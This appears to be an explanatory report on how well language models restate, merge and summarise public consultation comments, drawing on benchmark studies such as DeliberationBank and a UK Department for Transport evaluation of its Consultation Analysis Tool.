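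The length of the drafts helps to explain these additions. The models' drafts averaged 178 characters whether annotators accepted or corrected them. The models had shortened the original units behind the accepted drafts, which averaged 203 characters, but lengthened those behind the corrected drafts, which averaged 143. Annotators cut the corrected drafts to an average of 120 characters, and in 40% of these cases the final version was a stretch of the model's text with the rest deleted. Very short comments may therefore need more checking than their length suggests.

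The researchers also estimated how closely each model's drafts matched the final text, using a score for shared word sequences where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.94 and the smallest model lowest at 0.90. However, annotators produced the final text by editing the draft, and people tend to stay close to a suggestion they have seen (anchoring). In a separate test, GPT-4.1 restated units whose final text had mostly started from other models' drafts, and it scored 0.45 on the same kind of measure. Much of that gap probably reflects different but acceptable wording. Counts of errors by type are more informative than either score.

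### Training a smaller model on the corrections

Lequeu and his co-authors then trained several small open models on the corrected restatements. The best, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, added analysis in only 2 of 100 sampled outputs. The researchers compare this with 19% for GPT-4.1, but 19% is roughly the average for all four original models. The rate for GPT-4.1 calculated from their figures is about 15%.

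Training did not remove the other errors. The small model misunderstood or oversimplified 12% of the sampled units, compared with about 3% for the four original models, as inferred from the earlier figures. Different people did the checking, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the model seems to have learned to leave things out instead of adding them.

The researchers consider omissions less worrying because they do not attribute to people anything they didn't say. This is debatable in a consultation. If someone supports a road charge on the condition that rural buses improve first, a restatement that omits the condition makes their support appear unconditional.

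A small model was clearly good enough at splitting contributions into units. Two annotators' divisions of the same contribution matched with an F1 of 0.77 when half of the words in a unit had to overlap, and 0.44 when the boundaries had to be identical. A small French model trained on the data scored 0.83 on the looser measure, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.73. Annotators agreed well on which passages were proposals, with an F1 of 0.80, but less well on justifications (0.61) and observations (0.52), because citizens often use an observation as a reason. This ambiguity could also cause problems for any later attempt to merge comments by their reasons.

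The study covers one language and one consultation, and it excludes contributions longer than 600 characters. Annotators in the HyEnA study disagreed most about long comments, so error rates could be higher for the excluded contributions.

### Checking restatements with another model

A department with 100,000 restatements can't have people check them all, and might use a second model instead. Lequeu et al. did this with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. It chose the trained model's restatements over the original drafts in 231 of 348 cases. Against the versions that annotators had approved, it chose the trained model's by 194 to 111. The researchers think the trained model stayed closer to the citizens' wording. They may be right, but a judge model that chooses another model's text over the human standard also needs to be tested.

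Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, ran such a test with four current open models as judges. He took 80 explanatory passages and changed one qualifier in each, for example from "some streams" to "all streams". One version left the rest of the passage as it was, and in another a model reworded everything except the changed sentence. Each judge decided whether the passage still had the same meaning as the original, and the correct answer was always no.

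The judges missed far more changes to qualifiers when the surrounding text had also been reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 60 of 77 reworded passages, compared with 12 of 73 in which only the qualifier had changed. GLM 5.3 Flash, the most reliable judge, wrongly approved 18 of 78 reworded passages, compared with none of the 74 in which only the qualifier had changed. In one case, DeepSeek approved a passage despite describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

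A short checklist removed most of these errors. The judge had to compare every claim, qualification, negation and frequency word, and reject a passage if anything had changed. Three of the four judges then approved at most one altered passage each, and the fourth approved 19 of 80.

Kaliutau did not include ordinary paraphrases that kept the full meaning, so it is unclear how many good restatements the checklist would reject. The rewording also often changed other details, and the test used explanatory prose, which is tidier than citizens' comments. The result is still directly relevant to restated comments, where nearly all of the wording changes and a lost "some" or "unless" is easy to miss.

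### Merging arguments with similar wording

Repeated contributions are a problem for citizens as well as officials. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* that repetition makes it hard for participants to find proposals they might support. Software usually looks for repeats by comparing embeddings. This works if texts with similar embeddings express similar opinions, but people on opposite sides of a debate often use the same words.

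Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this with 875 sets of three statements. Each set started with a real opinion from an online deliberation. GPT-4o wrote the other two statements, one expressing the same view in different words and one expressing the opposite view in nearly the same words. For example, if the original said that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, the opposite version would change "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place".

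An embedding model passes if it places the opening opinion closer to the statement that shares its view. The researchers describe the gap between the two similarity scores as a sum:

similarity to same view − similarity to opposite view = difference due to stance + difference due to wording and style

The usual measure, cosine similarity, gives the two parts equal weight. In these sets the stance part should be positive and the wording part negative, so the model fails whenever wording has the larger effect. The best of four widely used embedding models passed 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The others passed 27%, 8% and 6% of the time.

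On real votes and comments, the same models ranked statements correctly 58% to 65% of the time. Blair and colleagues say the difference arises because people who share an opinion also tend to share vocabulary, which makes similar wording look like agreement. By the same logic, the models could separate someone who expresses a common opinion in unusual language from the people who agree with them.

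Sorting comments into supporters and opponents before merging avoids the worst of these errors. Altemeyer and colleagues' own merging system handles each side of a debate separately. It uses one of the embedding models that did badly in the test, retrained on pairs of debate arguments that people had matched. Governments can often sort comments this way because many consultations include a tick-box question on whether the respondent supports the policy. Sorting does not help distinguish between two different objections to the same policy.

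Restating comments before merging also seems to help. When Lequeu and his co-authors grouped the Grand Débat units by their embeddings, restated units formed tighter and better separated groups than the originals, with a separation score of 0.59 rather than 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. Tighter groups are not necessarily better, since a model that removes differences between comments also makes them easier to group.

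The researchers partly addressed this by using the restated units only to form the groups, then giving GPT-4.1-nano pairs of original units from the same group. In 90% of cases, it rated these pairs as more coherent than pairs from groups based on the original wording, so smoother prose does not fully explain the gain. But a coherent pair can still contain two distinct reasons, and the test did not check for lost distinctions.

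### Key points from newer models

Altemeyer et al. also come close to a component test of rewriting. Their system groups the arguments, then uses a language model to write a sentence for each group. They kept the grouping method and changed the writing model, though they also chose the best settings for each version. On debate arguments, three of the models scored 0.84 to 0.85 on a combined measure of coverage and lack of repetition, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.77. The gap was wider on posts from a debate forum, where the same three models scored 0.88 to 0.90 and Llama scored 0.73.

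Llama tended to write very short points, such as "Offers freedom" and "Has many freedoms" on whether the United States is a good country to live in. Both are accurate, but a reader can't tell how they differ. Prompting for a short sentence, as HyEnA does, may therefore remove the detail that distinguished two groups of arguments.

The models used in *ArgCMV* had a harder task because they had to find the points without a prior grouping. GPT-4o-mini read all the comments on one side of a Reddit debate and listed their key points, and GPT-4o then decided which comments made each point. Two of the researchers checked about 130 arguments for missing points. The first found at least one in 15.7% of the arguments and the second in 17.1%, mostly in long arguments that made several points.

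The two researchers found missing points at similar rates, but often in different arguments. Their kappa was 0.33, which implies that both found an omission in only about 7% of the arguments, while at least one did in about 26%. The error rate therefore depends on whether one or both researchers must find an omission for it to count.

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between steps in annotating news reports. One step, deciding whether two reports describe the same event, resembles merging arguments. A model found seven times as many of these links as a simple word-frequency method, but was still far from replacing experts. In another step, extracting details of an event from a report, experts adopted 60% of the model's suggestions and worked 25% faster. Questions about news events have more definite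 answers than questions about opinions, so merging opinions is likely to be harder.

### An invented merge that loses a distinction

Suppose that a government plans to make every household replace its gas boiler, and offers a grant for half the cost. Four people object:

- A: "Families on low wages can't find the other half."
- B: "My mother lives on her pension. She could never pay for this."
- C: "The grants will cost the Treasury billions."
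- D: "The country is in debt and can't afford another scheme."

A model merges these comments and writes "The plan costs too much." The minister reads that cost was the main objection and cuts the grant, which makes the plan worse for A and B. The summary has lost the distinction between the cost to poorer households and the cost to the state. Most of the usual checks would miss this:

| Check | Result |
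|---|---|
| Does the sentence fit each comment? | Pass, four out of four |
| Does the sentence avoid adding anything that the comments do not contain? | Pass |
| Does every comment belong to a group? | Pass |
| Could one change to the policy answer all four objections? | Fail: a larger grant would help A and B but add to the cost that worries C and D |

HyEnA's precision scores are based on the first check, so this merge would score a perfect 1. It would fail a checklist like Kaliutau's because the sentence no longer states who pays. But most good summaries of a group would also fail, because any such summary leaves out details of the individual comments. The checklist is better suited to restatements of a single comment.

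The last check works because it focuses on how the distinction would affect the decision. It leads to two sentences, one about households that cannot afford their share and another about public spending. None of the studies above tested this check, and it would not suit every topic, since some objections have no obvious remedy. But it requires reading only the comments in one group, and officials are well placed to judge the effect on the decision.

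People also need an alternative to merging when they are unsure. Anastasiou and De Liddo propose a design in which software finds similar arguments and a person decides whether to have a model write a combined version or to link the arguments as similar and keep both. If the person links them, a report could group the two objections under "cost" and still count them separately.

### What makes a step bounded

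A step is bounded if a person can check the result without repeating the whole analysis. The tests above suggest four conditions for this.

The input has to be small enough to read in full, such as one comment or a group of four arguments. The 10,000 comments behind a list of key points are too many.

The task has to be definite enough that competent people given the same instructions would mostly accept the same answers. Restating one comment without adding or dropping anything nearly meets this standard. Deciding whether two arguments make the same point does not, since HyEnA's annotators disagreed about it. More specific instructions might help, such as asking whether the same policy change would address both arguments.

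Each output needs a link to the exact comments behind it, in the citizens' own words. If a model has restated "families on low wages can't find the other half" as "the plan is unaffordable", a person who checks the merge against restatements will not see that the original comment was about families on low wages.

Finally, the error has to be measurable, so that two people who count the mistakes in a sample by type get similar results. The Grand Débat study shows why the types matter, since adding a reason and dropping a condition call for different corrections. For merging, an error rate means little until the people counting agree on what an error is.

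Restating a single comment is a bounded step under these conditions, and so is writing the text for a small group of comments that people have already checked for coherence. Merging two arguments meets the conditions on size and source but does not yet meet the other two.

A narrowly defined step can still produce many errors in a large consultation. Lequeu and colleagues applied their trained models to about 240,000 contributions and obtained 300,748 units. If the error rates from their sample of 100 hold, about 6,000 restatements contain added analysis and 36,000 misstate or oversimplify the original. These errors also carry over into later steps, where an invented reason can put a comment in the wrong group. Gu and colleagues point out that researchers often test models on separate subtasks instead of whole workflows, and a test of restating alone would not detect these grouping errors.

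## Benchmarks of complete summaries written by models

A model that writes a whole summary groups comments that make the same point, selects which points to include and allots space to each one. Testing the finished summary can catch errors that build up across these steps, but it rarely shows where they began. Someone also has to judge whether the summary is good, and people with different opinions can reasonably disagree about that.

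### Early results

In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, tested a model on submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Riotact (2024) reported that ASIC staff and the model, Meta's Llama2-70B, were given the same instructions, to focus on references to ASIC and explain what they meant. Five ASIC employees then scored the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the model's 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024).

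The assessors complained that the model missed key points, included incorrect information and "made strange choices about what to highlight". They generally agreed that its summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts. Three of the five said afterwards that they had suspected they were in an AI trial, which may have affected the marks they gave.

The trial is weak evidence about current models. The project team had one week to optimise the model and its prompts, and Llama 2 could take in only about 3,000 words at a time. By 2025, researchers were giving models 1,000 citizens' opinions to summarise. No published study seems to have repeated the trial with a newer model, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the model and ASIC's staff remains.

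Factual errors seem to have become less of a problem. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, checked 41,331 summaries of news articles written by the AI features of three web browsers. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article did not confirm, often because of loose wording or added background. A news article is easier to summarise than hundreds of conflicting submissions, so error rates in consultations may be higher.

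*An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, an early follow-up to the HyEnA study, tested writing key arguments and matching comments to them as separate tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote key arguments well but matched comments to them poorly. The researchers scored matching from 0 to 1, with higher scores for methods that rank true matches above false ones. GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 on debate arguments and 0.27 on the Dutch COVID-19 comments, while the best specialised programs scored 0.82 and 0.61. Such a model could therefore describe an argument well but miscount the people who made it.

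GPT-3.5 did even worse when the researchers kept only the arguments that few people had made. These arguments were often about different subjects from the common ones. In the Dutch comments, 64% of the noun phrases in the rarer arguments did not appear in the more common ones, though this is partly because the test set was small. The model's matching decisions were also almost unrelated to how much human annotators agreed, so they could not be used to predict where people would read a comment differently.

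### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces a much larger test called DeliberationBank. The researchers chose ten questions on American public life. Five asked people to take a side, for example on accepting more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, they recruited 300 people in the United States to write one opinion each, which gave 3,000 opinions in total. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised samples of these opinions in various sizes, three times each, and produced 750 summaries.

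Another 4,500 people judged the results, six to each summary. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Representativeness: how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it provides.
- Neutrality: whether it presents a balanced and unbiased view of the issue.
- Policy approval: whether the rater would approve of policy-makers using it to make decisions.

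Raters also compared the summary with another one on the same question. Writing an opinion first gives them something specific to look for in the summary. However, the model was not given the raters' opinions, so a rater with an unusual view might give a low score to a summary that faithfully covered every comment in its input.

To compare more models than people could rate, the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each criterion. Eighteen models summarized samples of 10 to 300 opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion in its sample. The table shows some of the average scores, with a rough conversion back to the raters' five-point scale.

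| Model | Average score | Approximate rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.622 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.615 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.609 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.583 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.571 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.571 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 3.4 |

The models' scores are close, and their order is sometimes surprising. Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored higher than Qwen3-30B and both versions of DeepSeek's large model. Either small models are nearly as good at this task, or the judge fails to detect most of the difference in quality.

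There is some reason to doubt the judge's rankings. The researchers compared its ranking of the five original models with the ranking from human ratings. The two agreed perfectly on informativeness, but their correlation was only 0.60 on representativeness, the criterion closest to the purpose of a consultation. A random ranking of five models would reach at least 0.60 about one time in six.

Average scores rose as the sample grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models don't make use of larger sets. But the rise is odd, since ten opinions should be easier to represent than a hundred. Larger samples may have led the models to write longer or more general summaries, which the judge preferred. The plateau also doesn't show what happens to rare points, since the average can stay level even when summaries omit them.

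The position of an opinion in the list made no consistent difference in tests of GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-30B, which used lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions on two questions. The type of question mattered a little, with 11 of the 18 models scoring higher when people had to take a side. The researchers suggest that open questions produce more varied answers, which are harder to summarise.

### Lower scores for minority views

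To examine minority views more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. Respondents were also asked whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the models' summaries scored up to 0.08 lower on representativeness for people who said yes than for everyone else, or about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. On AI, the gap was about 0.02.

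The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions. It compared each opinion's embedding with those of others on the same side or theme, and marked the most isolated ones as minority opinions. The gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. It averaged 0.036 across all ten original questions and was similar for every model, at 0.031 to 0.040. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001.

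These two definitions pick out very different people. Fewer than one in ten of the opinions that either method marked as a minority view were marked by both. One person who felt in the minority wrote that they were unsure about the effect of tariffs and wanted more data, which many others also said. The software picked out someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A policy-maker might want to hear the opinion about race but could safely ignore the comment about kombucha.

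The gap of 0.036 is an average, so it could mean that summaries represent every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that they represent most of them normally and omit a few. The omitted opinions would matter most in a consultation, but we cannot tell from the published scores which is true.

The gap may also come partly from the judge, DeliberationJudge, which was trained on ordinary opinions and may give lower scores to any unusual text, whatever the summary contains. The random groups rule out an effect of group size but not this bias. People did not rate the summaries against the minority opinions. An official limited to one page would probably also leave out the mention of kombucha, but nobody wrote a human summary for comparison.

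### Why models are weak judges of summaries

The researchers also tested general-purpose models as judges, giving them the same instructions as the human raters. Without examples, no model's scores correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings on any criterion. Larger models did better than small ones. Giving GPT-5 five worked examples raised one measure of its correlation on representativeness to 0.42, but its correlation on informativeness was only 0.12.

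The task is difficult partly because a judge has to predict how satisfied a particular person would be with a summary, knowing only a short statement of their opinion. Two people may write the same sentence about tariffs, but one may be content to see the point mentioned while the other wants it near the top of the summary.

The human ratings are also noisy, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* does not measure how noisy. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the paper cannot show how closely two people's ratings would correlate. A correlation of 0.4 is respectable if two people would reach only 0.5 with each other, but poor if they would reach 0.8.

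DeliberationJudge reached an overall correlation of about 0.48 with people's rankings, at a small fraction of the cost of a large model. This leaves more than three-quarters of the variation in those rankings unexplained. It may be good enough to compare averages over thousands of ratings, but an official could not rely on it to approve a single summary.

The trained model did much worse on new topics. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for two more questions, on banning phones in schools and on flexible working, with 100 opinions and 100 raters for each. They also trained GPT-4.1 on the original ratings to see whether a larger model would do better on new topics. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

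| Judge and questions | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge, original ten | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| DeliberationJudge, two new | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, original ten | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, two new | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

How the researchers divided their data may explain some of the fall. They split the individual ratings at random into training and test sets. Since six people rated each summary, almost every summary in the test set had also appeared in training with someone else's rating. The judge could therefore have learned which summaries people tended to like, knowledge that would not help it on a new question.

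Every consultation has new questions, so a department that wanted to use a judge like this one would first need people to read and rate summaries on its own topic.

### Inclusion bias in parliamentary summaries

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measured how well summaries represented each speaker without asking a judge for an opinion. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates, containing 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006. For each speaker, another model then used only the summary to reconstruct what that person had said. If the reconstruction resembles the original speech, the summary has included the speaker's points and attributed them correctly.

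BERTScore, the measure of similarity in meaning that the HyEnA study used, can rate a summary that misattributes opinions above an accurate one. In an invented debate about office spending, John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A faithful summary scored 0.79. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions still scored 0.72, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. Comparing one speaker at a time lowered the swapped version to 0.50 and the paraphrase to 0.56.

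This approach also separates omission, which lowers recall, from misattribution, which lowers precision. The researchers call these errors inclusion bias and hallucination bias, respectively. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

When the models summarised a debate in one step, most of them represented speakers in the middle less well than those at the start. The researchers first tried telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers, but this had no significant effect on the pattern. They then had the models summarise each speech under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position and any proposals. In the fullest version, the model next combined all the issues, all the positions and so on, and only then wrote the final summary. The researchers' regression results imply these average scores for speakers at different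 points in a debate:

| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Staged | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | One step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | Staged | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | One step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | Staged | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The staged method represented speakers more equally, but partly by representing the first speakers less well. The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-5's one-step summaries represented middle speakers better than Claude Sonnet 4's staged summaries did. A simpler version of the staged method, which went straight from the individual speeches to the final summary, increased the bias toward late speakers in the two smallest models.

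DeliberationBank found no effect of order, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the parliamentary study. One of the two models it tested for order effects was a smaller version of GPT-5, which also had little order bias in the parliamentary study. The parliamentary speeches are also much longer than DeliberationBank's opinions, and DeliberationBank, unlike the parliamentary study, gives full credit to a summary that covers an opinion because somebody else expressed it. A department can easily test for order effects by shuffling its comments and running the summary again.

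Scores were also worse for speakers of languages other than English, especially languages less common online. The researchers expected official English translations to remove this gap, but it remained. They suggest that the translations had lost information, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The multilingual software that calculated the scores may also work less well for these languages.

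Claude's summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties said than what other parties said. The difference was mainly in recall, which means the summaries left out positions rather than inventing them. Phi-4 had a similar bias that was visible only with the staged method, because its one-step summaries had left out so many speakers from every party. Fixing one bias can therefore reveal another, which a department may miss if it tests only its first version of a prompt.

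Consultation summaries rarely name individual citizens, so officials would need to adapt the measure. They could use it for organisations, or ask a model to reconstruct from the summary what each group of respondents had said.

### Changes in sentiment and framing

A summary can include every argument and still misrepresent how strongly people feel. Suppose someone writes that they are furious about the closure of the day centre their mother uses, and the summary records "concerns about access to services". The topic is right, but a minister would not learn that the closure had made anyone angry.

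In their browser audit, Xia and colleagues measured this kind of change by using software to rate the tone of 13,777 American news articles and their summaries.

| Emotion | Articles expressing it whose summaries toned it down | Articles without it whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Xia and her co-authors treat less anger as an improvement, which is reasonable for news, but in a consultation the anger is part of what the government asked to hear. Microsoft Edge toned down 73% of angry articles and Perplexity's Comet browser 42%, so designers seem to have some control over how much anger is lost.

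Flattening can also affect one side more than the other. Summaries softened 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The researchers think the difference may reflect how writers express these views rather than a preference in the models. Even so, if opponents of a plan respond to a consultation with more emotion than its supporters, a summariser that tones down emotional language will weaken the opponents' case more.

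Earlier work also found that outright reversals are rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared the tone of product reviews and news interviews with that of their summaries by four older models. The tone changed in 21.86% of cases, mostly to or from neutral. For news interviews, summaries turned negative text neutral in 9% to 13% of cases and neutral text negative in 7% to 9%. Fewer than 1% went from positive to negative or the reverse.

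Preference training, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer, may explain some of the flattening. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small models this way and found that sentiment varied 30% to 40% less across their summaries than before the training. Three people who read 50 pairs of summaries also judged the ones written after training to be more neutral.

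Their explanation is less convincing. They mainly blame a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version during training. But the earlier version wrote the more emotional summaries, so a stronger penalty should have preserved the emotion, whereas in their results it removed more.

Models may be especially likely to leave personal experience out of summaries. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists read summaries of people's life stories by three small open models, and consistently commented that the models left out or glossed over weighty emotional events. *DOCKET* (2026) found a similar tendency when models wrote their own comments on proposed US regulations. Procedural points made up 60% of the claims in the models' comments and 16% in human comments, while claims from experience made up 0.8% in the models' comments and 5.8% in human ones. *DOCKET* did not test summaries,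 but it warns that a summary with the same slant would tell an agency what a typical lawyer thinks, which the agency already knows.

Summaries with less emotional language can still push an interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined summaries of BBC articles for framing, meaning emphasis or wording that pushes readers towards one interpretation. They used 15,499 summaries written by 27 systems. A human summary of one article reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary, which also fit the facts, described the country as hit by a growing scandal. In political news, experts and software together classed about 53% of the human summaries as framed, and the rate was higher for nearly all of the larger models.

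This result and the finding that browser summaries have less political bias can both be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Xia and colleagues compared each summary with its source article, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared models' summaries with human ones. A summary can be calmer than its source and still be more slanted than one written by a person. The systems in the framing study are also older, and each summary was only about a sentence long, which forces a choice of emphasis.

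### Accurate sentences, wrong balance

Suppose that a council proposes closing a high street to cars and receives 1,000 comments, each giving one reason. Two hundred people support the closure and 800 oppose it. A model writes a summary of five sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | Side | Comments giving this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents said the street would be safer for children. | For | 90 |
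| Respondents expected cleaner air. | For | 70 |
| Respondents welcomed more space for cafés. | For | 40 |
| Respondents worried about access for disabled people. | Against | 430 |
| Respondents thought that shops would lose trade. | Against | 370 |

Every sentence in the summary is true and every comment is represented, so precision and coverage are both 100%. But three of the five sentences, or 60%, favour a closure that only 20% of respondents supported, and those three come first. A councillor who skims the summary could easily conclude that most people liked the idea.

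Asking respondents whether the summary reflects their view would not reveal the problem, because all 1,000 could answer yes. DeliberationBank's representativeness score similarly checks one opinion at a time. Its neutrality score might not help either, because a rater who has not read the other comments can't know that the split was 80 to 20, and may even prefer a summary that gives both sides similar space.

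Giving each side space in proportion to its support would correct the balance but lose distinct reasons that only a few people gave. In a five-sentence summary, supporters would get one sentence, and the model would have to merge child safety, clean air and cafés or drop two of them.

Giving numbers avoids this trade-off. The summary could first state that 800 of 1,000 respondents opposed the closure, then give every reason with its count. The model should not estimate these figures while it writes. In DeliberationBank, models were prompted to use percentages if they needed statistics, but the researchers do not report checking whether the percentages were right. A tick-box question can supply the overall split, and theme mapping the count for each reason.

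*REFER* (2025) uses four model calls. The first works out how often each opinion occurs, the second writes the summary, the third compares the summary with the frequencies, and the fourth revises it. If the first call miscounted an opinion, no later check would catch the error. The scoring guide in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) covers how common a summary makes each opinion seem, with separate marks for including opinions and for keeping their direction. The high street summary would lose marks only on how common it makes each opinion seem.

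## Blind comparisons with human coders

People who read a summary can say whether it seems fair, but they can't tell what it left out unless they have also read the comments. A blind evaluation addresses this problem by having people analyse the comments without seeing the model's output. Researchers then compare the two analyses.

One of the most detailed blind evaluations by a government is of the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which the UK's Department for Transport developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, covers this test and CAT's use in live consultations.

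### How CAT works

CAT runs on Google's Gemini models. It gives a model the consultation question, background on the policy, definitions of key terms and the responses, in batches. The definitions guard against out-of-distribution failure, since a specialist term may have a meaning in a particular consultation that the model's training data didn't cover.

Several model runs, which the department calls "analysts", each process the same responses and produce a list of themes. The software shuffles the responses before each run because models can miss text depending on its position in a long input. Using several runs also makes the list more varied and less dependent on a single reading of the comments.

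The lists overlap heavily, so further model calls merge similar themes into one list and give each theme a title and a description. Merging can erase distinct reasons. To limit this, CAT can draw up separate lists for people who agree and disagree with a proposal, or for organisations and individuals. It also keeps an audit trail, so officials can read the model's explanation for creating or merging a theme and trace the theme back to the original lists. Those lists are better evidence than the model's explanation, which may be plausible but inaccurate.

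CAT also extracts what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few respondents made but that could matter for policy. This feature protects minority views, but it relies on the model to identify them. Officials can easily reject a golden insight but are much less likely to notice one that the model left out. If three of 5,000 respondents made a point, a random sample of 200 responses has only about a 12% chance of including any of them.

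Officials then read a random sample of responses and review the list. They can remove, reword, merge, split or add themes. The Department for Transport puts most of its checking effort into this step, because a mistake in the list affects everything that follows.

Finally, several model runs decide which of the approved themes each response mentions, and CAT assigns a theme only if a majority of runs agree. This guards against one-off errors, but not against mistakes that all the runs make. For example, if three runs are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time.

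### Themes found by CAT and by people

The blind evaluation covered 11 questions, 9,100 responses and 165 themes that people had identified. Only three of the questions, with 200 responses each, came from a real government call for ideas on transport strategy. Crowd workers wrote the other 8,500 responses, which averaged 30 to 40 words. Answers to real consultations can be much longer; those to a call for evidence on ports averaged 260 words.

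Without human help, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes, a recall of 0.75. Recall ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 across the questions. Precision was 0.50, so half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. In publicity from April 2026, Google credits CAT with "up to 90% accuracy (various measures used)". For finding themes, the 90% figure is the recall from live consultations, in which officials started from CAT's list.

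Whether 0.75 is a good score depends on how much two human lists would overlap, and there is little evidence on that. In *Optimizing Generative AI's Accuracy and Transparency in Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2025) had two people separately analyse an interview with a migrant nurse and midwife, and an independent reviewer then rated how similar their codes and themes were. That comparison is a poor benchmark for CAT, because it covers a single interview and both people had revised their work after feedback from two experts. In the Dutch COVID-19 study, HyEnA's list contained 25 of the experts' 30 arguments, or 83%.

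The Department for Transport gives three possible explanations for the low precision:

- People missed themes that were in the responses.
- People saw the themes but did not think them important enough to list.
- The model invented themes.

The first would count in CAT's favour, and the second would mainly take up reviewers' time. The third would be serious, because a minister could read about a concern nobody had raised. The evaluation can't distinguish between the three, since software did the matching and nobody checked the unmatched themes against the responses.

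Differences in detail may also explain some of the mismatch. When the department tried CAT on past consultations, some of the human lists had very general themes, such as "Benefits (general)", where CAT listed specific benefits. The length of the human list probably matters too, because a longer list gives each of CAT's themes more chances to match. CAT's precision averaged 0.40 on one set of crowd-worker questions, where people listed about 12 themes per question, and 0.57 on another, where they listed about 22. However, length can't be the whole explanation, because precision was 0.60 on the transport questions, which had only about 11 human themes each.

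Checking the unmatched themes would not take long. *In your own words* (2026), a study of free-text survey answers about identity, had people check 100 responses for each of 24 themes that software had identified. The same check on CAT's unmatched themes would at least show which had no basis in the responses.

The blind test also provides little evidence about golden insights. Its human lists do not separate rare themes from main ones, so the department could not report how many rare themes CAT found. The department scored golden insights only in live consultations, where reviewers had already seen CAT's suggestions.

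### A model as the judge of matches

To calculate precision and recall, the department had a model judge whether each CAT theme expressed the same point as each human theme. Comparing 12 themes with 10 takes 120 judgements, and the department repeated the test five times, so an automatic judge saved a lot of work. In tests against human labels, the judge scored an F1 of 0.8. That figure appears to average its scores on matching and non-matching pairs. Most pairs do not match and are easy to reject, so its score on matching pairs alone was probably lower.

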